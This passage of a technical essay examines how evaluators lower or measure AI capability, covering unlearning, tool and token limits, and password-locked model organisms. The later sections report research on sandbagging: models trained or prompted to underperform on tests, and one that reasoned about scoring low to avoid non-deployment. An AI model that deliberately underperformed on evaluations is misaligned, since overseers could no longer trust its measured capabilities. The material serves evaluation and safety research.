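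Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits than the 16 that models often use. Four bits allow 16 values and three bits only eight, apart from a scaling factor shared by a group of weights. The amount of quantisation can therefore change only in coarse steps, and the milder ones may have no useful effect. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of a small code-writing model. With repeated sampling at k = 8, the 4-bit version scored 74.9% and the 16-bit version scored 74.6%.

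Quantizing a model to three bits can seriously harm its accuracy. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) attributes much of this harm to models failing to stop reasoning. Such failures made up 26% of errors at 16 bits and 52% at three bits, and their number rose 7.3-fold. The paper concludes that the models can still think but cannot stop. However, if its figures all come from the same set of problems, total errors rose about 3.7-fold and errors of other kinds more than doubled, so failure to stop does not explain all the harm.

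A model that runs on too long in one attempt may finish in another, which would leave pass@k high, but the error counts alone don't show that this happens. For factual questions, even the direction of quantisation's effect is uncertain. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) found that quantisation affected recall differently across models and layers, and occasionally improved it. A designer should therefore measure each quantised model on the target tasks instead of inferring its p from the number of bits.

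### How easily a removed capability returns

Removal is shallow if the model stops showing a capability but its weights still contain most of what the capability requires. To test for this, researchers can train the altered model further and measure how much faster it learns the capability than a model that never saw the removed material. They need the comparison because a model that never had the capability will also acquire it with enough training.

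O'Brien and colleagues note that at most a few hundred steps of training consistently undo earlier safeguards applied to finished models. Their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text. They also tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity on unwanted material. Further training quickly undid it, even on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

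Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with the medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens as one that had undergone RMU, while a model trained without the medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues report a much larger advantage for document filtering, more than tenfold. The two teams used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods, so neither ratio is general.

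Lee and colleagues tested why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both further on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A new model that started from random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Copying the outputs had suppressed the bilingual model's Korean without removing it from the weights.

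Distillation trains one model to copy another's outputs. Lee and colleagues found that distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one also slowed relearning, in some cases making it almost as slow as in a model trained on filtered data. Unlearning has to work well first, because the fresh model copies whatever the unlearned one still does.

Full distillation takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried adding noise to the unlearned model and using distillation to repair it. With more noise, relearning was slower but the repair took longer. At the strongest setting, the result matched filtered training with 60–80% of the compute. The benefit was less clear on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model from Google. Relearning slowed, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data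 as the original training.

Deleted layers are hard to make up for. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models with layers removed on 10,000 worked solutions. This helped the models that had lost two or three layers, but they remained far behind the original, especially when allowed to reason at length. Retraining on a much larger scale might still restore them.

### "Never learned", "damaged" or "suppressed"

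Only filtering before training supports the claim that a model never learned something, and that claim depends on how much of the relevant text the filter catches. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the list of terms caught about 98% of the relevant documents, so some relevant documents would have reached even the strongly filtered model. "Trained without the text that this filter flagged" is more accurate. This wording also doesn't rule out that the model could infer the information from other text or read it in its prompt.

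"Damaged" accurately describes a network when layer deletion, added noise or heavy quantisation measurably lowers its performance under the stated conditions. The word doesn't mean that a particular fact or skill is gone, because the model may retain the ability to solve a problem but get stuck in a loop before it answers.

Even if an unlearned model fails every attempt, it is safer to describe the capability as "suppressed" than as removed. Researchers can make a stronger claim if they distil the unlearned model into a fresh one and the new model relearns the material no faster than a model trained without it. That claim still applies only to the kinds and amounts of further training they tried.

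## Tools, interaction depth and compute

A researcher can also lower a model's success rate without changing its weights, by restricting the system around it. An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop to act in. A capability checkpoint includes the model's tools and settings, so each restriction creates a different checkpoint from the same weights.

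In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured how large the effect can be. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that involve looking up two facts in turn, and varied how many searches it could make in each attempt.

| Searches allowed per attempt | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
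| 0 | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3% |
| 1 | 30.7% | 60.9% | 67% |
| 2 | 34.1% | 65.4% | 76% |
| 5 | 36.3% | 67.5% | 77% |

### Why repeated shallow attempts cannot replace a deeper one

One example in the paper is "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" An agent with two searches can look up the film to find the director's name, then look up the director. An agent with one search finds the name but can't look it up. More independent attempts don't help, because each starts afresh and the agent has to use its only search to find the name again.

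The agent could still succeed by memory or luck. Suppose the first lookup returns a random six-digit code, and the answer is filed under that code. An agent limited to one search would have to guess the code, with a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so its chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts is about 0.01%. An agent that can make two searches and gets each right 90% of the time succeeds in 81% of attempts.

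Real questions enforce interaction depth less strictly. Qwen answered 67 of the 100 at least once with a single search, although Zhai and colleagues say that one search can't answer a question of this kind. It may have recalled the missing fact, guessed a common answer, or retrieved the second paragraph directly, since each search chose from only ten paragraphs. A designer who needs questions to require the full depth should use invented facts that no model could recall or guess, and check that pass@k stays near zero at lower depths.

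Zhai and colleagues' measure, PASS@(k,T), is pass@k when each attempt allows up to T rounds of tool use. They calculate it separately for each T with the usual unbiased estimator. With T = 0, it is ordinary pass@k without tools.

On a second set of questions, which compare two things, Qwen's pass@1 fell from 31.6% with two searches to 18.6% with five. With 6,400 attempts at each depth, the fall is too large to be sampling noise. It contradicts the paper's proof that PASS@(k,T) never falls as T rises. The proof assumes that the limit only cuts attempts off and doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so an attempt that succeeds within two rounds would also succeed with five available. Perhaps the model kept searching when it could already have answered. Whatever the cause, a designer has to measure each depth separately.

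### Comparing SFT and RL at a fixed depth

Zhai and colleagues developed the measure to test whether RL teaches agents anything new. They trained two more versions of Qwen on the same 200 problems, half comparison questions and half sequential lookups. The SFT version learned to reproduce one expert solution per problem, built from annotations of the relevant paragraphs. The RL version made eight attempts at each problem, with up to five searches per attempt, and received a reward only when its final answer was correct.

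They then tested all three versions on 100 new problems in each of three categories. The mathematics problems allowed no tools, and the training had not included mathematics. The other two categories allowed up to five searches. The table shows how many problems each version solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Category | Base | SFT | RL | Solved by RL but not base | Solved by base but not RL |
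|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison (two independent lookups) | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Sequential lookups | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Equal totals can hide differences. The base and RL versions both solved 84 mathematics problems, but only 81 of these were the same.

On sequential lookups, the RL version had a slightly lower pass@1 than the base model (33.5% vs. 36.3%) but overtook it at about four attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite crossover in mathematics and programming.

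The SFT version did worse than the base model at every number of attempts, probably because of diversity collapse. In 64 attempts at a sequential question, the base model used 40 different sequences of searches on average, the RL version 46 and the SFT version 15. The SFT version solved three questions that the base model failed, but failed seven that the base model solved.

### How strong is the evidence for a new capability?

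Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do on sequential lookups. The main evidence is that the agent gained five questions and lost one. If each of those six questions had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time.

Combining the two search categories gives ten questions gained and two lost, a split that would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This is better evidence that RL helped with searching, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that the substantial expansion is specific to sequential lookups. The evidence that RL beat SFT on those questions is also stronger, at nine to one.

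Other results in the paper show that a difference of this size can easily arise. The SFT version solved every mathematics problem that the base model solved, plus five more, although its training contained no mathematics. An RL checkpoint saved 150 steps before the final one solved 78 sequential questions, only one more than the base model.

Zhai and colleagues also ran a bootstrap, which used each question's observed success rate to simulate new sets of 64 attempts. This method can't show whether the base model would eventually solve the questions it failed, because an observed rate of zero produces only failures. Even so, the 95% intervals overlap, with 2 to 8 questions solved only by the RL version and 1 to 5 solved only by the base model. The RL version solved an average of 77 questions in the simulations, compared with 81 in the actual run, so it must have solved several questions with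 only one or two correct attempts out of 64.

A question with no successes in 64 attempts can still have p above zero, as the earlier bound showed. If RL raised p from 0.5% to 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts would rise from 27% to 73%. The question would often move from "unsolved" to "solved" even though the base model could already solve it about once in 200 attempts.

This matters because the paper defines expansion strictly, as solving a problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. The paper attributes the result to RL making successful strategies more common when the base model already used them occasionally. But if the base model ever uses a successful strategy on a question, its p is above zero, so solving that question is not an expansion under this definition.

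On the five questions that only the RL version solved, the base model usually found the first fact but then reworded the same search, searched too narrowly or picked out the wrong name. Zhai and colleagues therefore think RL mainly improved how the model used what it found. But when they held the search results constant and swapped only the model that wrote the final answer, the number of correct answers changed by at most one.

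The experiment used one 7-billion-weight model, one search tool and one temperature, and did not test depths beyond the five rounds used in training. Its method is still useful to someone building capability checkpoints. It shows that a comparison needs the per-problem results at each depth, and that 100 problems are too few to establish a difference of four problems.

### What a token budget counts

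A limit on interaction depth caps the number of rounds but not the amount of text in each one, so evaluators often cap tokens as well. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark for judging scientific ideas, reports that raising an agent's message limit from 15 to 30 or 50 often increased token use more than proportionally.

An agent usually rereads its earlier messages in every round, so input tokens grow faster than the number of rounds. If each round adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads everything so far, 15 rounds use 120,000 input tokens and 30 rounds use 465,000, almost four times as many.

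The definition of a token budget also varies. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens and 10 hours per run. An output token counted twice as much as a new input token, and a stored input token that was reread counted a tenth as much as a new one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counts input, output and reasoning tokens equally. A budget of 5 million tokens therefore allows different amounts of work in the two set-ups.

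### How scores rise with the budget

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular tested how much agents benefit from larger token budgets on hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes AISI's tests, which allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

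AISI notes that it had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely and couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Newer models gained more than older ones under the same type of scaffold, so the model must matter too.

AISI later extended the work to other subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with five attempts per task in each condition. They also included earlier results from two sets of hacking tasks. An attempt could use between 5 million and 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the conversation became too long for the model to read at once, the model replaced earlier rounds with a summary and continued.

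AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, performance rose by about 22% with budgets of up to 5 million tokens, whereas published evaluations typically allow 64,000. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

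AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of performance against compute. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the last score is a lower bound on what the model can do in that set-up. A flat curve is also inconclusive, because it may reflect a limit on rounds or time, or a scaffold that manages long conversations badly.

Some of these gains come from submitting repeatedly rather than working longer on a single answer. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. After each submission, the model was told whether the answer was correct in one condition, and only that it had been saved in the other. Repeated submission improved results on every benchmark. Because later submissions in a run can draw on earlier ones, the run's success rate is not pass@1 for a single answer. A capability checkpoint's settings must include the number of submissions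 and the feedback the agent receives.

Generating more text can also lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion weights on 60 competition mathematics problems, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell. The models answered without tools, so the result may not apply to agents that can test their work.

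### Using a token cap to set the success rate

A token cap gives a designer finer control than a limit on rounds. Suppose an agent eventually solves a task in 40% of attempts, and a quarter of those successes need fewer than 4 million tokens. A cap of 4 million tokens then lowers the success rate to 10% per attempt. If the quickest possible success takes 2 million tokens, a cap of 1 million lowers the rate to zero, and no number of attempts will help.

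The designer doesn't need a separate experiment for every token budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which evaluates security agents, applies lower budgets to runs that have already finished. The designer could do the same by running one set of attempts with a generous budget, recording how many tokens each success took, and calculating p(B) for every smaller budget. Comparing budgets on the same runs also removes the noise from drawing new attempts.

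This works only if the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower cap. In *Agent in a Bottle*, agents could check how many tokens they had left, and an agent that can do this might hurry or choose a simpler method when the budget is small. The designer should rerun such an agent under the chosen cap.

A token cap affects long tasks more than short ones. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for each task with the time the task takes a skilled person. Minute-long tasks took thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks took millions, and AISI estimates that week-long tasks would take billions. A tight cap can therefore reduce p to zero on the longest tasks while leaving it unchanged on the shortest, which is close to the all-or-nothing pattern. A designer who wants similar success rates on every task needs tasks of similar length or a separate cap for each task.

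Redwood Research, in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, warns against confusing the tendency of larger tasks to use more compute with the benefit of using more compute on a given task. An agent may use a billion tokens because the task is long, even if it uses them as efficiently as on a short one. An evaluator has to vary the amount of compute on the same task to find out whether more of it raises p.

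### One long attempt or several short ones

With a fixed total budget B, a user can make one attempt with B tokens or k attempts with B/k each. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − (1 − p(B/k))^k.

Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time with 10 million tokens. The same budget allows ten attempts of 1 million tokens each. If each short attempt succeeds 2% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 18%, and the long attempt is better. If each succeeds 5% of the time, that chance rises to 40%. The better choice depends on how steeply the success rate per attempt, p, rises with the token budget, so two checkpoints with the same p at one token cap can respond differently when a user divides the budget.

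McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing the budget helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model only had to answer a question. It helped least on tasks such as software engineering, where the agent changes files and builds on its earlier work. A fresh attempt has to repeat that work before making further progress.

### A simulated network attack that usually fails

In AISI's exercise The Last Ones, a single attempt is unreliable and the token budget matters greatly. The exercise simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier AISI paper, covered seven models released up to February 2026. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved their progress by up to 59%, but the best single run completed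 only 22 of the 32 steps.

In April 2026, an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each, and completed 22 steps on average. Its performance was still improving at that limit, so 30% is a low estimate of its success rate with more tokens. AISI later reported that no model had finished the exercise with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluation capped at 10 million per attempt would have recorded no successes, however many attempts it included.

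The unbiased estimator gives a 92% chance of at least one success in five attempts. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only ten attempts. The 95% interval for p, the success rate per attempt, runs from about 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in five could be from about 29% to over 99%.

AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later Mythos checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the early and later Mythos checkpoints had the same true success rate, a gap at least as large as their 3 against 6 would still appear about 37% of the time. A second exercise gives better evidence of improvement, because the early checkpoint could not complete it and the later one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

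Both checkpoints were called Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes some of the disagreement about the model to the shared name, because some people were citing results from the early checkpoint, which performed much like GPT-5.5. A model's public name is therefore not enough to identify a capability checkpoint.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the five-attempt figure does not apply to a well-defended company.

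### What restriction is good for

A designer can restrict a system exactly and without retraining, for example by removing a search tool, allowing only two rounds or stopping every attempt at 4 million tokens, and can later restore the original system completely. Because the weights stay the same, any difference in success must come from the changed setting, apart from sampling noise. *Agent in a Bottle* instead varies the model and keeps the scaffold the same, so that differences between results reflect the models.

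AISI already caps models at 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress on short hacking tasks, which keeps success rates in a measurable range. It also uses a simple scaffold, and acknowledges that both choices understate what models can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't estimate how long a task must be before they start to fail. With the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt only when AISI removed the cap.

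Some restrictions are too coarse to reach a chosen pass@1. In the first table, one search raises Qwen's pass@1 from 1.1% to 30.7%, and no number of searches gives 5%. A designer could make the search tool available at random in 13% of attempts, which gives a pass@1 of 0.87 × 1.1% + 0.13 × 30.7%, or about 5%. The designer has to make a new random choice for each attempt. If the choice were made once for each question, the tool would never be available for most questions, and repeated attempts would add little.

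### What restriction cannot imitate

Taking searches away from a better model would lower its score to the base model's level, but the failures would have a different cause. On the sequential questions, raising the limit from two searches to five allowed the base model to solve only one more question in 64 attempts. It failed the remaining 23 with plenty of searches available, so the cause must lie elsewhere, for example in how the model uses search results.

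In a test of elicitation, it matters whether a model searches badly or has had its search tool removed. A better prompt or further training may improve poor searching, and an evaluator can measure by how much. No prompt can bring back a missing tool, while restoring it recovers the whole capability at once, and neither result shows much about whether an elicitation method can draw out a weak skill. Further training without the tool might also teach the model to guess or memorise answers, because it can't practise the missing step.

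Removing a tool can cause failures unrelated to missing information. With no searches allowed, the base model solved only 6 of the 100 comparison questions in 64 attempts each, while the SFT version solved 67. Many of these questions ask which of two things is older or larger, so guessing should often give the right answer. The base model probably didn't give a usable answer in most attempts, perhaps because it kept trying to search. SFT may have taught it to answer without searching.

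The point where an agent stops doesn't always show what it lacks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the model's progress whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. *Transect* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in a research agent that spent only about 22,000 tokens on ideas for solutions. The agent may have preferred easier work, the scaffold may have supported scientific work poorly, or the transcript may have left out some of the reasoning.

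A designer can separate some of these causes by giving the agent the result of the step where it stalled and letting it continue. If it then completes the later steps, it can probably follow a long plan but lacks the skill for that one step. If it soon stalls again, even on steps it can do in isolation, the problem is more likely the task's length.

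## Models in which a capability is present but locked

An evaluator who needs a failing model that is known to have the skill can use a locked model. The builder starts with a model that can do the tasks, measures how often it succeeds, and then makes it perform badly unless a certain condition is met, such as the prompt containing a password. The builder can check the hidden ability at any time by supplying the password.

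Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the password lock in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to find out when fine-tuning reveals an ability that prompting misses. They say a model exhibits a capability if it does well on a representative set of tasks, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do well. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, because that would supply the ability. A password-locked model possesses the capability but exhibits it only when the prompt contains the password.

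### Training with and without the password

SFT creates the lock by training the model on a strong model's answers to prompts that contain the password and a weak model's answers to prompts that don't. The locked model learns to imitate the strong model when it sees the password and the weak one when it doesn't.

For programming problems, Greenblatt and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model on GPT-4's solutions and used it as the strong model. The weak model was Pythia-1B, which has about 1 billion weights. They trained it to imitate the strong model because otherwise it often made no real attempt at the task. The locked model started from the same DeepSeek model as the strong one, so it had the capacity to match the strong model's answers.

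If the weak model's attempts succeed 5% of the time, a locked model that imitates it well will also succeed about 5% of the time. A perfect imitation would match the weak model's success rate on each task, so a designer could choose a weak model that already has the intended histogram of p. The designer still needs to measure the locked model's success rates, because a strong model may not reproduce all of a weak one's errors. When Greenblatt and colleagues later fine-tuned their locked models on answers from Llama 7B, the models became more accurate than Llama 7B.

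The lock also works less well when the condition is hard to learn. When each difficulty level of mathematics problem had a different password, the models did better than intended without the password and worse than intended with it.

### Models that aim for a requested score

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of it. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), that study showed that a prompt could make models do badly specifically on tests of dangerous capabilities, and that models could adjust their performance to resemble a less capable system.

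*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes another early experiment, in which a model was told in its instructions that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. It did worse than without that instruction, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports a test in which a model told to reach a low accuracy answered a simple question incorrectly.

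Asking a model for a particular score may be a convenient way to reach a pass@1 target, but it doesn't determine pass@k. A model that receives each question in a separate conversation can't count its earlier successes. To score 5%, it has to choose when to answer correctly, either at random on each attempt or based on something in the question. These two methods give very different results over a hundred attempts.

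Later researchers mostly trained the condition into the weights, so it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. They also developed new kinds of lock, which made it possible to compare different kinds.

### Four locks on the same questions

In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) built four kinds of lock and tested them on multiple-choice science questions. They used three open models with 7–8 billion weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

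- The prompted lock is an instruction to answer wrongly. The weights stay the same.
- The fine-tuned lock is a password lock. SFT on 240 questions taught the model to give the right letter with the password and a wrong letter without it.
- The RL-trained lock is open by default. RL rewarded right answers to ordinary prompts, and wrong answers when the prompt announced an evaluation.
- The rerouted lock starts as a fine-tuned lock. More training then changes the network's internal activity whenever the password is missing.

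They made each trained lock five times per model, with different random seeds. With one prompted lock per model, this gave 48 organisms.

| Lock | Organisms | Accuracy when open | Accuracy when locked | Opened by a single internal edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 3 | 87–96% | 2–14% | 3 |
| Fine-tuned | 15 | 83–98% | 0–4% | 12 |
| RL-trained | 15 | 80–97% | 20–27% in 13 organisms, 0–1% in two | 13 |
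| Rerouted | 15 | 59–98% | 20–33% | 0 |

The models locked by fine-tuning scored far below the 25% expected from guessing, so they must have identified the right answers to avoid them.

Most of the RL-trained locks scored close to 25%, as random guessing would, but ten of the fifteen models gave the same letter to every question. Always answering B, for example, is wrong about three-quarters of the time, so it earns most of the available reward, and training seems to have stopped improving at that point. If such a model also gave that letter on every repeated attempt, its pass@10 would still be about 26%. Random guessing has almost the same pass@1 but, as shown earlier, a pass@10 of 94%. Tan and colleagues scored only the top answer to each question, so their results don't show how the models would score with repeated attempts.

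The last column of the table comes from a test of how each lock works inside the network. A model carries its working state from layer to layer as a long list of numbers. Tan and colleagues found the direction in which this state differed, on average, between locked and open prompts. They moved the state at a single layer along that direction to its value on open prompts. A lock counts as opened if this closed at least 70% of the gap between locked and open accuracy. The edit never worked on the rerouted locks, which change the whole state across many layers. Two locks with similar scores can therefore respond differently to the same elicitation method.

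The two kinds of password lock were also less exact than a normal password check. Tan and colleagues saved the network's internal results from reading the password, then inserted them while it answered a question without the password. This fully opened the locks, and results from a wrong password in the same format worked about as well. Tan and colleagues prove that, apart from rounding errors, inserting the saved results is equivalent to putting the same text in the prompt, so typing a similar wrong password should also open the lock. Builders should test similar wrong passwords, because an evaluator might otherwise unlock the model by accident.

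The builder also needs to measure open accuracy, because a finished organism may have lost some of the original model's ability. With the password, two of the rerouted organisms answered only 59% and 67% of questions correctly, while the other thirteen answered at least 84%.

### Random locks and task-keyed locks

The success rate over many attempts depends on the form of the lock, even when pass@1 is the same. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of attempts when unlocked and never when locked. A random lock that opens on 1 attempt in 18 gives a pass@1 of 90%/18, or 5%. A task-keyed lock that is always open on 1 task in 18 and always closed on the others also gives 5%.

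| Lock | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens at random on 1 attempt in 18 | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| Opens on 1 task in 18 | 5% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Opens on 1 task in 18, with 1% success on the other tasks | 5.9% | 15% | 65% |

The random lock reproduces the even checkpoint from earlier, and the task-keyed lock comes close to the all-or-nothing one. In the third row, a 1% success rate on the locked tasks adds less than one percentage point to pass@1 but about 60 points to pass@100.

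The simplest way to make a random lock is to let the scaffold insert the password in randomly chosen attempts. If a task has success rate u when open and l when locked, and the scaffold opens the lock with probability r, then

p = r·u + (1 − r)·l.

To reach a target p, the designer sets r = (p − l)/(u − l). With u = 90%, l = 1% and a target of 5%, r is about 4.5%, or 1 attempt in 22. The designer can use a different r for each task and so build any histogram whose rates lie between the locked and open levels. The scaffold has to make a new random choice before every attempt, as with the search tool that is only sometimes available.

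A designer could instead train the model to make the random choice itself, but then the lock depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose the first word of the answer determines whether the model opens, and the opening word has a probability of 1/18 at temperature 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 1:17 to 1:289. The model then opens on only 0.34% of attempts, and pass@1 falls to 0.3% and pass@100 to 27%. At temperature 0 it never opens, so the capability seems to be absent. Greenblatt and colleagues scored their models at temperature 0, so their tests could not have revealed such a random lock.

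Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built a real task-keyed lock in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They trained a model to look for security flaws in short programs. Without the password, it reported the types of flaw that a weaker model usually finds and withheld the types that the weaker model usually misses. They tested it three times on each of 49 easy and 51 hard flaws. Their percentages correspond to 146 successes in 147 attempts on the easy flaws and 1 in 153 on the hard ones. It therefore succeeded in 49% of single attempts and found 50% of the flaws at least once in three attempts.

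### A lock with too little training

Finke and colleagues also found that training can fail to produce a lock. After 300 training steps, the model ignored the password and behaved like an average of the locked and unlocked models. The lock worked after 600 steps at a learning rate five times as high.

This suggests that stopping a lock's training partway could also produce an intermediate success rate. But an intermediate average can arise in two ways, and Finke and colleagues don't report which one they observed. Their training data paired each withholding example with an honest one, so a model that hasn't yet learned to use the password might give either kind of answer with equal probability, like a random lock. It might also learn to withhold some types of flaw before others, which would make it a task-keyed lock.

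Repeated attempts make the two cases easy to tell apart. The original model found the hard flaws 71% of the time and the model with the finished lock found them 0.7% of the time, so the average success rate per attempt is 36% in both cases. If every hard flaw has the same success rate and the model opens at random on half of its attempts, pass@10 is 99%. If the model is always open on half of the flaws and always locked on the rest, pass@10 is 53%.

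An average of 36% is also far above a target of 5%, so a designer would have to stop the training later. Because the two settings that Finke and colleagues describe differ in both training length and learning rate, they don't show how quickly the lock forms. Inserting the password at random into prompts for a fully locked model is more predictable.

### Testing whether a skill is locked or missing

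An evaluator without the password can use the recovery test described earlier for removed capabilities, training the model briefly to see whether it improves faster than a similar model that lacks the skill. A few examples may bring out a skill the model already has, but they can't teach a model to program from scratch.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that, on tasks that require a long answer, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because an example with a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorise. Demonstrations in one locked subject usually unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password. Demonstrations in a subject that the builder had not locked were much less effective.

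In Finke and colleagues' experiments, even unrelated training unlocked a password-locked model. After 64 steps on ordinary chat answers, which can't have taught the model to find security flaws, its success rate on hard flaws rose from 0.7% to 31%. The same training lowered the original model's rate from 71% to 32%. The two models ended up almost equal, so the training had removed nearly all of the lock's effect. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, by contrast, resisted much longer training on the missing subject.

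Locks may be easy to open because the builder adds them to a finished model. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small networks to apply sequences of simple functions, with a lock that disabled 16 of the 32 functions. Networks that learned the functions and the lock together needed 2–4 times as many examples to unlock as networks that learned the functions before the lock, but the number was still small.

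When nobody can write good demonstrations, an evaluator can use RL, but only if the locked model sometimes succeeds. In one of Greenblatt and colleagues' methods, the model made one attempt at each of 640 problems. They fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers and repeated the process 50 times. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, a round produces about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the training set. At 1%, it produces about six, and randomly chosen wrong answers fill the other 58 places.

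RL recovered most of the hidden performance in programming. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is very bad at the subject. When a locked model performs very poorly, the locked skill can therefore look missing under RL, even though a few demonstrations would reveal it.

### An auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether investigators could recognise locked models without knowing how they were built. A red team prepared five models. Cedar did badly on many kinds of task unless it received a password, and Oak did badly only on hacking challenges that involved using tools. The other three were benign. Two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that could mislead the investigators, and the third was a small model padded with layers that did nothing.

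A blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one model correctly. It suspected all three benign models and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

The blue team then received up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. For each task it tried, it fine-tuned the model on one correct solution written by a stronger model, then kept the version whose score had risen the most. Cedar improved on every task it had been failing and scored higher than it did when given the password. The blue team now recognised Cedar as locked, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

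It ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking challenge. Taylor and colleagues did this after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password raises the score by only 13 points, so the training must have done more than unlock the capability. Demonstrations of other tasks had no such effect on Oak, whereas Cedar usually improved on several tasks after a demonstration of one. A recovery test can therefore miss a task-keyed lock unless it includes the locked task.

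Some benign models also improved, one by 10 points on difficult science questions. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way, so the models could repeat the moves in the demonstration. Keeping the best-scoring version probably also exaggerated some gains. Taylor and colleagues conclude that training is better at removing underperformance than at showing whether it was deliberate. They recommend that developers train models on the tasks in their evaluations, whether or not they suspect a lock.

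The evidence for this is limited. The study had one blue team and ten organisms, five of them from a simpler practice game, which is too few for a reliable detection rate. Both locked models in the main game started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and every task had a clear correct answer.

Taylor and colleagues also warn that password locks may be easier to undo than sandbagging that comes from a model's own reasoning or goals. One possible reason, according to Greenblatt and colleagues, is that the builder has specifically trained the hidden behaviour, so fine-tuning may recover it more easily than an ability that was never singled out. Success on a password lock may therefore be weak evidence that an elicitation method works in harder cases.

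## Why one score does not describe competence

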